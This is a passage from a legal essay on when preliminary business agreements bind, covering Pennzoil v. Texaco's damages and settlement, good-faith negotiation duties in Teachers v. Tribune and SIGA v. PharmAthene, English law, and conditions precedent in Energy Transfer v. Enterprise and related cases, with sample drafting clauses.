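But Texaco had called no expert of its own at trial. Irv Terrell, one of Pennzoil's lead lawyers, told Curriden and Shrake that Texaco's lawyer, Dick Miller, disliked presenting a rival figure because it looks like admitting liability. The jurors therefore heard Pennzoil's three methods of valuation, which Texaco challenged only through cross-examination. The appeals court upheld the jury's figure because evidence supported it and no other expert contradicted it, so the ruling is weak evidence of what Pennzoil lost.

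### Punitive damages, bankruptcy and settlement

The jury added $3 billion in punitive damages after finding that Texaco had acted in wanton disregard of Pennzoil's rights. Texaco argued that it had relied on legal advice that there was no contract. The appeals court said such advice was an important factor but did not rule out punitive damages. In February 1987 it held that $1 billion was enough to punish and deter, and said it would reverse the judgment unless Pennzoil gave up the other $2 billion. It did not change the $7.53 billion in compensatory damages.

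Epstein objected to any punitive award, because there is little to punish if Texaco sincerely believed that the sellers were free to sell to it. The objection is stronger where the marker is ambiguous, and the court itself said that the press release could reasonably be read either way.

By then the judgment threatened Texaco's survival. It came to $11.12 billion with interest when Casseb entered it in December 1985. To stop Pennzoil from seizing its assets during an appeal, Texaco needed to post a bond of about $12 billion, which DeCrane said it probably could not obtain. A federal judge in New York let Texaco post $1 billion instead, but the US Supreme Court overturned that relief on 6 April 1987 (Curriden and Shrake, 2025, *The 40-Year Legacy of Pennzoil v. Texaco*).

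Texaco filed for bankruptcy protection six days later. On 2 November the Texas Supreme Court refused to hear its appeal, according to *Texaco, Inc. v. Pennzoil Co* (1988), the Court of Civil Appeals of Texas order that closed the case. On 19 December the companies settled for $3 billion, about a third of the reduced award before interest but six times Epstein's highest estimate of the loss.

Cutler and Summers (1988), in *The costs of conflict resolution and financial distress*, used market prices to estimate that the dispute reduced the combined wealth of those with claims on Texaco and Pennzoil by more than $3 billion. During the litigation, Pennzoil's shareholders gained only a sixth of what Texaco's lost. About two-thirds of the lost combined wealth returned when the companies settled. The loss was larger than most estimates of the lawsuit's direct cost, and Cutler and Summers suggested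 that it may reflect disruption to Texaco's business.

The estimate depends on the period and on what one counts. An earlier working paper from the same research, *The Costs of Conflict Resolution and Financial Distress*, put the two companies' combined loss in share value at about $2 billion, with Pennzoil's shareholders gaining about 30 cents for each dollar that Texaco's shareholders lost. Fields (1990), *The wealth effects of corporate lawsuits*, also found a large combined loss.

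### Was the verdict right?

Yudof and Jeffers made the fullest argument for the verdict. Yudof was dean of the University of Texas law school. Jeffers was also qualified to speak on the law but had an obvious interest in the result. They stress that people with the power to sell control of Getty Oil signed a document called an agreement, which covered the price and the ownership of the company. The board then accepted the proposal at a higher price, and Pennzoil agreed to pay it. While the Getty parties were secretly negotiating with Texaco, none of them told Pennzoil that they thought the deal was still open.

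Other evidence points the same way. On 5 January, in a family lawsuit in California, one of Gordon Getty's investment bankers swore that the Pennzoil purchase was "a done deal". Petersen later told *Fortune* magazine, "We approved the deal but we didn't favor it." The Delaware judge had also thought that Pennzoil would probably prove a contract, without a jury or the courtroom rhetoric of Joe Jamail, Pennzoil's best-known lawyer. His view was provisional, though, because he was only deciding whether to block the Texaco deal before a trial.

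Yudof and Jeffers also make a concession that helps Texaco. They write that the memorandum was itself "subject to the execution of a definitive merger document", whereas Pennzoil told the appeals court that board approval was the only condition on its binding effect. If Yudof and Jeffers are right, the condition existed before the handshakes, and Texaco did not have to rely on a press release issued afterwards.

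Epstein argued against the verdict in an article for the magazine *Regulation*, written within weeks of the judgment, which discloses no stake in the lawsuit. He thought an outsider could not be sure whether the parties had meant to be bound. He believed Texaco would have done better to argue that the deal was too indefinite to enforce, since a merger this complex had many terms that no handshake or champagne toast could settle. If the parties had been unable to agree on those terms, he reasoned, the deal would have ended with nobody in breach.

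Texaco argued on appeal that the terms were too vague, but the court held that they were clear enough to show what would count as a breach and what it would cost. David Boies, one of the lawyers Texaco hired for the appeal, concentrated on whether the parties had intended to be bound. When a judge asked him whether companies had an agreement if they settled general terms and left their lawyers to work out the rest, he said it would depend on whether the lawyers succeeded.

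The court's analysis of the four factors gives Texaco another argument. The court found the reservation ambiguous, saw little part performance and agreed that a deal of this size normally needs signatures. Only the agreement on terms clearly helped Pennzoil, and that depended on the open points being minor. If the three judges had been deciding the facts themselves, they might have found no contract. Still, the sellers had acted towards Pennzoil as if they had a deal, and that was enough for a reasonable jury to find one. The size of the award is much harder to defend.

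### What deal lawyers did afterwards

Epstein predicted that companies would conduct future takeover talks on the clear understanding that no contract is final until they sign it. Curriden and Shrake, writing 40 years later, report that legal experts agree the case dramatically changed how companies negotiate mergers. Steve Dillard, who worked on Texaco's appeal, recalled that a legal author had written of a "Texaco chill" over mergers and takeovers. This evidence consists of recollections, some from people who worked on the case, not a comparison of merger documents from before and after 1985.

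Years before the Getty deal, Chromalloy and Universal Housing Systems signed a letter of intent stating that neither would be committed until they executed a contract. In their later dispute, the judge still treated the parties' intention as a question of fact, but the evidence was much clearer than in the Getty case. The Getty parties could have put a similar sentence in the memorandum of 2 January: "Approval by the board will not bind anyone, and no party will have any obligation until all parties have signed a definitive agreement."

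That sentence would have dealt with both weaknesses of the press release. It applies to the parties' obligations, not just to "the transaction", and it would have been in place before the directors started shaking hands. Companies later wrote such conditions into their preliminary documents, and the Texas Supreme Court enforced them in *Energy Transfer v. Enterprise*.

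## Agreements that bind people only to negotiate: Teachers v. Tribune and SIGA v. PharmAthene

The Houston jury had to decide whether Pennzoil had already bought its share of Getty Oil. Companies can also make a smaller promise, to negotiate in good faith toward a final contract on terms they have partly settled. Courts in New York and Delaware enforce that promise. In 2015 SIGA, a small drug company, was held liable for $113 million for breaking it, although the terms it had promised to follow carried the footer "Non Binding Terms".

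### A "binding agreement" with conditions attached

Leval (1987), in *Teachers Ins. and Annuity Ass'n v. Tribune Co*, set out the rules that federal courts in New York adopted and Delaware later borrowed. Tribune, a Chicago media company, owned the New York *Daily News*. In 1982 it wanted to sell the newspaper's building before the end of the year, while it had a tax loss to set against the gain. The buyer, a property firm named LaSalle, would pay much of the price later under a 35-year mortgage. Tribune needed cash at once, so it looked for a lender that would advance about as much as LaSalle would owe. It wanted the right to repay the loan by handing over LaSalle's mortgage, which it hoped would keep the debt off its balance sheet.

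Tribune approached six institutions, and five promptly declined. The sixth was Teachers, a large pension provider for people who work in education. Tribune asked it for a "firm commitment" by 15 September, and a week after that date Teachers posted a letter with a two-page summary of terms for a 14-year loan of $76 million yielding 15.25 per cent. Once Tribune countersigned, the letter would become "a binding agreement between us". But the loan also depended on final documents that satisfied Teachers and its lawyers.

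Tribune's outside lawyer advised it not to sign a letter containing the words "binding agreement". Scott Smith, Tribune's treasurer, signed without questioning the words because he did not want to lose the only willing lender. He added in a covering letter that Tribune's acceptance was subject to its board's approval and to documents that satisfied the company. A few days earlier, Tribune had signed a letter of intent with LaSalle that was expressly "not a binding agreement", so it knew how to avoid binding itself.

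Interest rates then fell steeply. If the rate for a similar loan had dropped to 12 per cent, Tribune could have saved about $2.5 million a year by borrowing elsewhere. Tribune's accountants had also begun to doubt that it could keep the debt off its balance sheet. In December Teachers dropped the demands Tribune had found unacceptable and asked for a meeting to settle the remaining points. Smith replied that a meeting would be pointless unless Teachers made the loan conditional on the accounting treatment, and Teachers sued.

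Tribune argued that it could withdraw because it had reserved its board's approval. Leval agreed that such a reservation, taken alone, suggests a party does not mean to be bound. But this one appeared alongside the words "binding agreement", so he read it as letting the board insist on proper documents and customary protections, not as letting Tribune abandon the loan because it had become a bad bargain. On Tribune's reading, Teachers would have been bound for three months to make the loan while Tribune waited to see where interest rates went, and Tribune had paid nothing for such an option.

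### What each type obliges a party to do

Leval distinguished two kinds of binding preliminary agreement, which courts now call Type I and Type II.

| | Type I | Type II |
|---|---|---|
| What the parties have settled | Everything they thought needed negotiating | The major terms, and a commitment to negotiate the rest |
| What each can demand | Performance of the deal itself | Honest negotiation of the open terms, within the settled ones |
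| If they never sign a final contract | The deal still stands | Nobody owes anything, provided both negotiated honestly |

If the neighbour in the van example has already bought the van, and the paperwork will only record the sale, he has a Type I agreement. Tribune and Teachers had a Type II agreement. The letter alone did not entitle either side to demand the loan, but it barred both from renouncing the deal, abandoning the talks or insisting on conditions that conflicted with the agreed terms.

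A party to a Type II agreement may still bargain hard over the open terms. If Tribune and Teachers had honestly failed to agree on the terms of the mortgage, Leval said, the commitment would have lapsed with neither side at fault. He would even have considered Teachers in breach if it had wrecked the talks by insisting on limits to Tribune's right to hand over the mortgage. Tribune's mistake was to refuse any discussion until Teachers accepted a new condition.

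Refusing to discuss a term within the agreed framework is also a breach. In *Teachers v. Butler* (1986), the same pension provider had promised a property developer a 35-year loan. It proposed a fee that the developer would owe if a default led to early repayment. The developer was entitled to object to the fee, but he rejected it without a counter-offer and refused to continue. The judge held that he had broken his duty to negotiate, and found that he did so mainly because interest rates had fallen.

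Leval warned courts not to find these commitments too readily, and said there is a strong presumption against a binding obligation when an agreement has open terms, needs further approvals and anticipates formal documents. Tribune's letter had all three features. Teachers overcame the presumption mainly because the letter was full of contractual language and Tribune had asked for a firm commitment. Expert evidence also showed that lenders sometimes treat such letters as binding.

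He reasoned that without enforceable Type II agreements, a borrower and a lender would have to pay lawyers to negotiate every clause before they knew whether they had a deal, and interest rates could change in the meantime. He added that a party can easily avoid being bound by refusing words such as "firm commitment". That advice would have helped Tribune, but it did not protect SIGA, whose term sheet was marked non-binding.

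### A smallpox drug and two signed contracts

Seitz (2015), in *SIGA Technologies, Inc. v. PharmAthene*, set out the facts for a majority of the Delaware Supreme Court. SIGA owned ST-246, an experimental drug for smallpox. By late 2005 it was running out of money, its largest shareholder would not invest more, and it needed about $16 million to finish developing the drug. It turned to another drug company, PharmAthene, which had walked away from merger talks with SIGA two years earlier. SIGA therefore insisted on outlining a licence before discussing a merger again.

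The two companies finished the outline on 26 January 2006. PharmAthene would receive an exclusive worldwide licence to develop and sell the drug, and would pay SIGA:

- a licence fee of $6 million, of which $2 million was due at the start;
- up to $10 million more as the drug reached sales targets and won approvals;
- royalties of 8 to 12 per cent of sales;
- half of any net margin above 20 per cent on sales to the US government.

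The footer read "Non Binding Terms". If the companies had stopped there, SIGA could almost certainly have changed its mind at no cost.

They went on to negotiate the merger, and in March PharmAthene lent SIGA $3 million to keep developing the drug. The loan agreement was an ordinary binding contract. Under it, if the merger fell through, the companies had to negotiate in good faith, aiming to sign a final licence "in accordance with the terms" of the January sheet. They put a similar clause in the merger agreement, signed on 8 June, and attached the sheet to both contracts.

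The next day, SIGA learned that it had won a $5.4 million government award for the drug. Its finance chief emailed a colleague that it was "a damn shame we had to merge". Over the summer the drug passed its first safety trial in humans, and in September SIGA won a $16.5 million contract to fund the rest of its development. The merger agreement allowed either side to withdraw if the merger had not closed by 30 September, and SIGA's board withdrew on 4 October. Two weeks later SIGA announced that the drug had fully protected primates against smallpox.

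PharmAthene then offered to sign a licence in line with the January terms. SIGA instead asked for $40 million to $45 million upfront, rather than $2 million, and half of the profits. It also sent a draft agreement for a jointly owned company on terms that strongly favoured SIGA. SIGA's managers privately valued the drug at $3 billion to $5.6 billion. PharmAthene said it would consider an equal split but maintained that the January terms were binding. On 12 December SIGA's lawyer replied that if PharmAthene insisted on this, the parties would have "nothing more to talk about". PharmAthene sued about a week later.

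### Why the footer did not protect SIGA

The footer meant that the January sheet bound nobody by itself, but it could not cancel the promise SIGA made two months later in a binding loan agreement. SIGA promised there to negotiate "in accordance with" the sheet, so the sheet's unenforceable terms became the standard for judging whether SIGA had kept an enforceable promise.

The marker still had some effect. The trial judge, Vice Chancellor Donald Parsons, found that the companies had not meant the sheet to be a binding licence or to require a final licence on exactly the same terms, so PharmAthene could not simply claim the drug on the January terms. But in 2013 the Delaware Supreme Court held that neither company could in good faith propose terms inconsistent with the sheet. Parsons later used the sheet's financial terms to calculate damages.

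SIGA could have stayed free to reject the January terms if the loan agreement had said, for instance, that the companies would discuss a licence "using the January terms as a starting point, which neither side has to accept". PharmAthene might have refused to lend on that basis, because the clause was its fallback if SIGA dropped the merger. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Delaware Supreme Court Reaffirms That Express Obligation to Negotiate Agreement* (2013) concluded more generally that companies should draft preliminary documents carefully and take promises to negotiate in good faith seriously.

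Businesspeople may also overlook the risk because parties usually follow non-binding agreements. Hwang (2018) found in *Deal Momentum* that parties to private mergers and acquisitions behave as though bound once they sign a non-binding agreement, and almost always go on to sign a formal contract with very similar terms. SIGA departed from that pattern when the drug's value rose so much that the old terms no longer looked attractive.

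### From $1.07 billion to $113 million

Parsons first ruled in 2011, after an eleven-day trial. He found that SIGA had negotiated in bad faith and that otherwise the companies would probably have agreed a licence. He thought PharmAthene's lost profits were too speculative to award as a lump sum, so he gave it a share of SIGA's future profits from the drug. He based this award partly on promissory estoppel, a rule that can protect someone who relied on a promise that was not a contract. According to Justia's *SIGA Technologies, Inc. v. PharmAthene, Inc* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected promissory estoppel as a basis because SIGA's promise was in an enforceable contract.

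In the same ruling, the court settled an open question in Delaware law. It held that a party can recover expectation damages for breach of a Type II agreement if the trial judge finds that the parties would have reached a final agreement but for the other side's bad faith. The court sent the case back to Parsons to reconsider the amount.

PharmAthene's expert, Jeffrey Baliban, projected sales of 91.9 million courses of treatment over ten years at $100 each, or roughly $9.2 billion. He deducted costs and the payments due to SIGA, and allowed for an 84 per cent chance that the drug would succeed. He then discounted future earnings at 23.1 per cent a year, so that $123.10 due in a year counted as $100, and arrived at $1.07 billion.

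Parsons kept the price and the chance of success but cut the expected sales. He moved the first sales from 2008 to 2010, excluded foreign sales and later replacement orders, and halved the estimate for the US military. At Baliban's discount rate, the two-year delay alone reduced the value of each sale by about a third. The final figure was $113 million, less than 11 per cent of Baliban's. ABI's *Delaware Court Orders Siga to Pay PharmAthene 113 Million* notes that SIGA also owed interest.

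The Supreme Court upheld the award in December 2015. Seitz wrote that PharmAthene had to prove with reasonable certainty that it would have made some profit, but that the amount could be an estimate. Where SIGA's breach had caused the uncertainty, the judge could resolve doubts against SIGA. Like Texaco, SIGA had weakened its position by criticising the other side's figures without offering its own. In *Negotiation in Good Faith*, Richter, Simmons and Weinstein (2016) warned that the ruling makes preliminary agreements riskier to sign.

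Justice Valihura dissented, arguing that most of the uncertainty came from regulators, buyers and the science, not from SIGA. She also thought Parsons had relied too much on a government contract that SIGA won years after the breach. That contract was for 1.7 million courses at $180 or more each, while Baliban had expected the national stockpile alone to buy at least 14.8 million. She would have limited PharmAthene to reliance damages, which Parsons had put at about $200,000.

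The choice of terms is also open to objection because Parsons had found in 2011 that honest talks would have produced a better deal for SIGA than the January sheet, with a roughly equal profit split and payments of about $40 million instead of $16 million. Suppose a course sold to the US government for $100 left a net margin of $70. Royalties aside, PharmAthene would have kept $45 under the sheet (the first $20 and half of the other $50) but only $35 under an equal split. The majority answered that the licence described in the 2011 finding was still "generally in accordance" with the sheet, but the award probably gave PharmAthene somewhat more than honest negotiation would have.

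### Why English judges refuse

In English law a bare promise to negotiate in good faith has no legal force. The leading case is *Walford v Miles* (1992). A couple named Miles had agreed, subject to contract, to sell their photographic processing business to the Walfords for £2 million. They promised to stop talking to other buyers if the Walfords' bank confirmed the finance by letter. The Walfords provided the letter, but the couple sold to somebody else. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, rejected the Walfords' claim for the lost purchase, and the Walfords kept only £700 in damages for a misrepresentation.

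The sellers' promise had no end date, so the Walfords argued that it included a duty to negotiate in good faith. They cited an American appeal decision, *Channel Home Centers v. Grossman*, that Leval had cited in *Tribune*. Lord Ackner rejected the argument. He reasoned that a negotiator may pursue his own interests, and may withdraw or threaten to withdraw in the hope of a better offer, and that a duty of good faith contradicts this freedom. He also found the duty too uncertain to enforce, because a seller could not know when he had a proper reason to stop, and a court could not police his reasons. A promise not to deal with others for a fixed period is enforceable, because a judge can tell whether the seller kept it.

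Ackner's worry about policing motives is strongest when the parties have settled little. When they have written down the main terms, a judge can compare a later demand with those terms. SIGA asked for at least $40 million upfront, against $2 million on the term sheet, and a judge could assess that request without a subtle inquiry into SIGA's state of mind. The remedy is harder to defend against Ackner's objection, since Parsons had to work out the profits from a licence that the companies never made.

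SIGA's promise to negotiate was also a clause in a binding loan agreement. In *Petromec v Petroleo Brasileiro* (2005), the English Court of Appeal suggested that a promise to negotiate in good faith might be enforceable when it forms part of a complete contract. The court's decision did not depend on that suggestion, so it is unclear whether PharmAthene would have won in an English court.

### Why sign a promise only to negotiate?

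Two American law professors, Schwartz and Scott (2007), offered an economic explanation. Companies often start a project before they know what form it should take or whether it will make money, and early spending helps them find out. A full contract would be premature, so they agree who will invest what, and when, and commit to pursue the project only if it proves profitable. One company may then delay its own spending and let the other take the risk.

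Suppose a laboratory and a manufacturer are planning a new product, and each agrees to spend $20 million on it this year. The product has an even chance of being worth $120 million, which they would share equally, and an even chance of being worth nothing. If both invest on time, each has an expected gain of $10 million (half of $60 million, minus the $20 million it spends).

Now suppose the manufacturer secretly waits until the laboratory's research shows whether the product will sell. If it won't, the manufacturer has saved $20 million. If it will, the late launch reduces the product's value to $90 million, and $70 million remains to be divided after the manufacturer spends its $20 million. Refusing a deal would not recover the money the laboratory has already spent, so the laboratory has little choice but to bargain over what is left. If they split that equally, each receives $35 million.

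| Expected result, in $ million | Both invest on time | Manufacturer waits | Manufacturer waits and repays the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10 | −2.5 | 17.5 |
| Manufacturer | 10 | 17.5 | −2.5 |
| Both together | 20 | 15 | 15 |

If the manufacturer waits, it gains $7.5 million and the laboratory loses $12.5 million. A laboratory that foresees this will not start, so a worthwhile project never happens. Schwartz and Scott therefore want courts to make a company that delays strategically repay whatever the other company can prove it spent. In the example, having to repay $20 million turns the manufacturer's gain from waiting into a loss, so it invests on time.

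A court can check the laboratory's receipts much more easily than it can value a product the companies had not yet designed. But Bebchuk and Ben-Shahar (2001), in *Precontractual Reliance*, showed that negotiators invest too little if they are never liable for each other's spending, and too much if they are always liable for all of it. Schwartz and Scott avoid this overinvestment by limiting repayment to cases of strategic delay.

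SIGA's breach took a different form. It did its own work on the drug, but demanded better terms once that work had succeeded. The award also gave PharmAthene its lost profits instead of its costs. Having to repay $20 million deters the manufacturer because that is more than it can gain by waiting. But a company that believes its drug is worth at least $3 billion will readily pay $200,000 to escape a licence. The Delaware majority called reliance damages no remedy at all for this reason, and it was right about deterrence.

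Other American courts have been more cautious. New York's highest court refused lost profits in *Goodstein v. City of New York* (1992), because awarding them would treat an agreement to negotiate as if it were the final contract. A California appeal court also refused them in 2002. The ice-cream company Baskin Robbins had reached a preliminary agreement to sell a factory's equipment to a buyer called Copeland and to purchase ice cream made there, but broke off talks about the purchases before the sale went through. The court reasoned that nobody could know what price the two would have agreed, or whether they would have agreed at all.

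Expectation damages are easier to justify when the preliminary document already fixes the numbers. In a 1991 case, Teachers sued another borrower that had tried to escape a loan commitment by insisting on a lower interest rate. The commitment set the principal, the rate and the repayment schedule, and the judge awarded the difference between the interest Teachers would have earned on the loan and what it could have earned on a similar investment at the time of the breach. Loans like these also fit the economic model poorly, because neither side needed to invest to discover whether the project was worthwhile. Tribune wanted to be certain of its money by December. *Designing and Enforcing Preliminary Agreements*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, criticises legal scholars for concentrating on a single purpose of preliminary agreements.

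The Delaware Supreme Court returned to Type II agreements in 2022, in a dispute between the cable company Cox and the mobile operator T-Mobile. When Cox settled a patent lawsuit with Sprint in 2017, it agreed to make Sprint its network partner before launching a mobile service, on terms they would negotiate later. T-Mobile then took over Sprint, and Cox chose Verizon instead. The trial judge barred Cox from launching with anyone but T-Mobile. The Supreme Court reversed because Cox had promised only to negotiate the open terms in good faith, and it sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether both sides had done so. The settlement contained no price, so T-Mobile would have had nothing like SIGA's January sheet for calculating its lost profits, even if the judge found that Cox had acted in bad faith.

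## Conditions that prevent an accidental deal: Energy Transfer v. Enterprise

SIGA's "Non Binding Terms" footer gave it little protection because SIGA later signed a contract that relied on those terms. In 2011 two American pipeline companies, Energy Transfer Partners (ETP) and Enterprise, used a much stronger marker. They agreed in writing that neither would be bound to go ahead with a proposed pipeline until both boards had approved it and both companies had signed definitive agreements. They then spent months selling the project to customers as a joint venture. After Enterprise left and went ahead with another company, a Dallas jury found that Enterprise had been disloyal to a partner, and the judge entered judgment for more than $535 million. The appeal courts reversed the judgment because the written conditions had prevented a partnership from forming.

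### Five months as "50/50" partners

The Texas Supreme Court gave the final ruling on 31 January 2020. Its chief justice, Hecht, in *Energy Transfer Partners, L.P. v. Enterprise Products Partners, L.P*, traced the project to a surplus of crude oil at Cushing, Oklahoma, a trading hub with no pipeline running south to the refineries on the Gulf Coast. In March 2011 Enterprise approached ETP about converting a natural gas pipeline that ETP owned along part of the route. They named the project Double E and signed three agreements:

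- a confidentiality agreement in March, which ruled out any legal obligation about the pipeline until the companies signed a definitive agreement;
- a letter agreement on 21 April, which required approval by both boards as well as signed definitive agreements, and let either company leave "for any reason" without liability until then;
- a reimbursement agreement on 27 April, under which ETP would pay half the cost of the engineering work, and which stated that it created no partnership or joint venture.

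The pipeline was worth building only if customers promised to ship at least 250,000 barrels a day for ten years at $3 a barrel. The companies marketed it together as a "50/50 JV" during an "open season", the period in which federal rules require a new pipeline's owners to invite such promises. They extended the open season twice, and on its last day, 12 August, Chesapeake Energy committed to 100,000 barrels a day. Enterprise withdrew three days later.

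About two weeks before the open season ended, Enterprise had begun talking to the Canadian pipeline company Enbridge without telling ETP. Chesapeake then became the main customer for Enterprise and Enbridge's joint project, which started carrying oil south in June 2012.

The companies had never signed a joint venture contract, so ETP could not sue on one. It argued instead that they had become partners by acting as partners. In Texas, partners owe each other a duty of loyalty, so one may not take for itself an opportunity that belongs to both. The jury agreed with ETP and set its loss at $319,375,000 and Enterprise's gain from its disloyalty at $595,257,433. The judge cut the award for Enterprise's gain to $150 million, and with interest the judgment totaled $535,794,777.40.

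### How a condition precedent works

A condition precedent is an event that must happen before anyone can enforce an obligation, as Myers (2017) explained in *Enterprise Products Partners, L.P. v. Energy Transfer Partners, L.P.* for the Dallas appeal court that first reversed the verdict. Some conditions must be met before a party has to perform a deal, and others before a deal exists at all, a distinction the appeals court drew in Pennzoil's case. The conditions in ETP and Enterprise's letter were of the second kind, as if the van owner and her neighbour had agreed that "we have no deal until we both sign the sale form".

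Partnership law made the case harder than an ordinary contract dispute, because under the Texas statute people who carry on a business for profit as owners form a partnership whether or not they intend to. Courts consider five factors:

- sharing profits;
- expressing an intent to be partners;
- sharing control;
- sharing losses or liability;
- contributing money or property.

ETP argued that the April letter was evidence on only one factor, intent, and that the jury had already weighed it against the rest of the evidence. In its *Petition for Review* (2017), ETP cited evidence that the companies had agreed to split earnings equally, run the open season jointly and hold no secret meetings with customers, and that they had told the public "dozens of times" that they were partners. It added that Enterprise had not disputed on appeal that this evidence met the statutory test.

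Hecht answered that the five factors are not the only law on the subject, because the statute lets other "principles of law and equity" supplement its rules. Texas courts also give great weight to people's freedom to choose their own terms, and Hecht quoted Sir George Jessel, the English judge in *Winn v Bull*, on the "utmost liberty of contracting". People may therefore agree that they will not be partners until a certain event happens. Such an agreement settles the question between the two companies before a jury weighs any of the factors. It does not bind outsiders, so a supplier who had relied on the "50/50" marketing could still have tried to prove a partnership.

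ETP also argued that a letter creating no "binding or enforceable obligations" could not impose a binding condition. Myers replied that such a condition prevents an obligation from arising rather than imposing one. ETP's other argument was that the letter had lapsed in practice when the companies dropped the plan to convert the old pipeline in June and decided to build a new one. This failed because the letter's definition covered the "construction (or conversion, as applicable)" of a pipeline from Cushing to Houston, which included both plans. ETP would have had a much better case if the lawyers had named only the old pipeline.

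### What would have counted as waiver

Enterprise could still have lost the letter's protection by waiving it. The Texas Supreme Court held that ETP had to obtain a jury finding of waiver or prove it conclusively, and ETP had done neither. The court also held that only evidence tied directly to the condition counts, so ETP needed to show that Enterprise had disavowed the requirement for signed, board-approved agreements or had deliberately acted inconsistently with it. Evidence that Enterprise had called ETP a partner and worked closely with it was irrelevant. If such evidence counted, Hecht wrote, a party in ETP's position "could claim waiver in virtually every case".

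An email from Enterprise's chief executive saying "we don't need the boards or a signed agreement, so let's treat this as done" would have been strong evidence that Enterprise had waived the conditions. If the companies had ordered steel and laid pipe together without board approval, their conduct would have been harder to interpret, because the letter required approval and signatures before any commitment to build. Joint marketing is consistent with waiting for approval, since the boards could not sensibly decide on the pipeline until they knew whether anyone would use it.

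The approach in *Energy Transfer v. Enterprise* is stricter than the one in *RTS v Müller*, but RTS was well into building the machines, while ETP and Enterprise were still finding out whether to start their project.

### Agreeing a price by email: Chalker v. Le Norman

Four weeks later, Hecht applied the same reasoning to a sale in *Chalker Energy Partners III, LLC v. Le Norman Operating LLC*. In 2012, eighteen owners of shares in about 70 oil and gas leases in the Texas Panhandle had put their shares up for auction. Before seeing the data, each bidder signed a confidentiality agreement with a "No Obligation" clause. Under it, no contract for a sale would exist "unless and until a definitive agreement has been executed and delivered". Letters of intent and other preliminary agreements would not count as definitive agreements unless both sides said so in a signed document.

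Le Norman Operating bid $345 million for everything, but the owners refused. On 19 November its head, David Le Norman, emailed a new offer of $230 million for 67 per cent. It listed seven terms, including that the parties sign a purchase and sale agreement (PSA) by the end of the month. He would accept no changes and gave the owners until 5 p.m. the next day. The owners voted to sell, and before the deadline their banker replied that they were "on board to deliver 67% subject to a mutually agreeable PSA".

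Jones Energy, which had lost the auction, then made an offer that the owners preferred, and the owners signed a PSA with it on 28 November. Le Norman's lawyer, who did not know this, sent a marked-up draft the same day. Le Norman sued the owners for breach of contract and Jones Energy for interference, the claim Pennzoil had brought against Texaco. It settled with Jones Energy.

The trial judge ruled for the owners without a trial. The intermediate appeal court in Houston, which had upheld the Pennzoil verdict 30 years earlier, reversed that ruling in 2017 and sent the dispute to a jury. *So You Think You Know What a "Definitive" Agreement Is?*, an article by the American law firm Weil, explains that the court found a gap in the clause, which listed documents that were not definitive agreements but never defined one. The emails named the assets, the price, a closing date and other key terms,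 so the court thought a jury could decide that they were a definitive agreement. It also thought jurors might find that the auction and its bidding rules had ended before Le Norman's new offer.

The Texas Supreme Court disagreed on both points. The confidentiality agreement was still in force, because the parties had written it to last up to a year and had not replaced it. The emails looked preliminary, since the two sides still had to negotiate an escrow agreement, a non-compete agreement and an agreement for operating the leases together, and no one had "executed and delivered" a contract. Hecht reasoned that if emails like these were enough to get a case to a jury, "No Obligation" clauses would mislead the people who relied on them to negotiate freely.

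Le Norman argued that the owners had waived their right to a signed agreement by calling themselves "committed to sell" and ignoring their own bidding procedures. The court required conduct "unequivocally inconsistent" with that right, and both sides had kept referring to the purchase and sale agreement, which was consistent with it. DAZN's executives also accepted an offer by email and then preferred a higher bidder, but no earlier clause required a signed agreement.

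### Why "subject to" may not be enough

Before the *Chalker* reversal, Weil's lawyers warned that writing "subject to contract" on agreed terms often fails to prevent a contract in America. They quoted New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, which demanded "less ambiguous and more certain language" in *Stonehill Capital Mgmt. LLC v. Bank of the W* (2016).

Bank of the West auctioned a loan on which the borrower owed about $8.8 million. Stonehill, an investment firm, bid $2,363,142. In April 2012 the bank's agent emailed that the bank had agreed to the bid "subject to mutual execution of an acceptable" sale agreement. The lawyers then exchanged drafts without serious dispute. In May the bank learned that Stonehill was arranging a refinancing that would make the loan more valuable, and withdrew. It eventually received $4,197,441 for the loan, about $1.8 million more than Stonehill bid.

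The court held that the bank was bound. Its reasoning, reprinted in Commercial Division Blog's *Acceptance of Bid at Auction Created Binding Agreement* (2016), depends on the difference between a condition for performing a contract and a condition for forming one. The auction rules required a winning bidder to sign a pre-negotiated agreement and pay a 10 per cent deposit, and the court treated these as steps to complete a sale the parties had already made. The bank had also reserved a right to withdraw any loan "from the loan sale", but the court read this as a right to take a loan out of the auction, not to cancel an accepted bid.

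The bank's email and the one in *Chalker* are almost the same. The sellers in *Chalker* won because every bidder had already agreed that there would be no contract without a signed definitive agreement, so the words "subject to a mutually agreeable PSA" repeated that rule. Bank of the West had no such rule. The New York judges contrasted the bank's papers with the auction terms in *Truman Capital v. Nationstar*, a 2015 federal case, under which the seller had no obligation to sell "unless and until" it signed and delivered a written contract.

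The words "subject to" still carry weight in New York after *Stonehill*. The bank in that case changed its mind purely for money, and Commercial Division Blog doubted how far lower courts would extend the ruling to other disputes. But in Texas too, the words may not settle whether a deal is binding. In *Foreca v. GRD* (1988), that question went to a jury after six amusement park rides were sold "subject to legal documentation". Schneider (2000), in *John Wood Group USA, Inc. v. Ico, Inc*, distinguished that phrase from a letter's statement that its sale terms were "not binding", and held that a judge could enforce the statement without a jury. American parties cannot rely on "subject to contract" as English solicitors do, and are safer spelling out what they mean.

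Suppose two companies are exploring a pipeline like Double E. A weak clause would be: "We agree to build the pipeline together, subject to a definitive agreement." A strong one would be:

"Neither of us is obliged to build a pipeline from Cushing to the Gulf Coast, and we are not partners, until both boards have approved the project and we have both signed and delivered a joint venture agreement. Emails, term sheets and joint marketing do not count as that agreement. Until then, either of us may stop for any reason, and may pursue the same project with someone else, without liability except under our confidentiality agreement. Only a signed document that mentions this paragraph can change it."

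| Added words | What they do |
|---|---|
| "Neither of us will have any obligation … until" | Make the condition govern whether a deal exists, which Bank of the West's email failed to do |
| "we will not be partners" | Cover a partnership, which conduct can create without a contract |
| "a pipeline from Cushing to the Gulf Coast" | Keep the clause in force if the design changes, as Double E's did |
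| "both boards have approved … signed and delivered a joint venture agreement" | Name events that anyone can check, and the kind of document required |
| "Emails, term sheets and joint marketing are not that agreement" | Close the gap that the Houston court found in *Chalker* |
| "may pursue the same project with someone else" | Warn each company of the risk before it spends money |
| "Only a signed document that mentions this paragraph" | Make it harder to waive the clause by accident |

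The last sentence is not a complete safeguard, because a court could find that the companies waived that requirement too. In *Murphy v. Seabarge*, a Texas case that Schneider discusses, a letter was "not intended to be a binding contract", but one party began paying himself the management fee it provided for. The court held that a jury could consider whether he had meant to be bound.

### Is it fair to let a partner leave?

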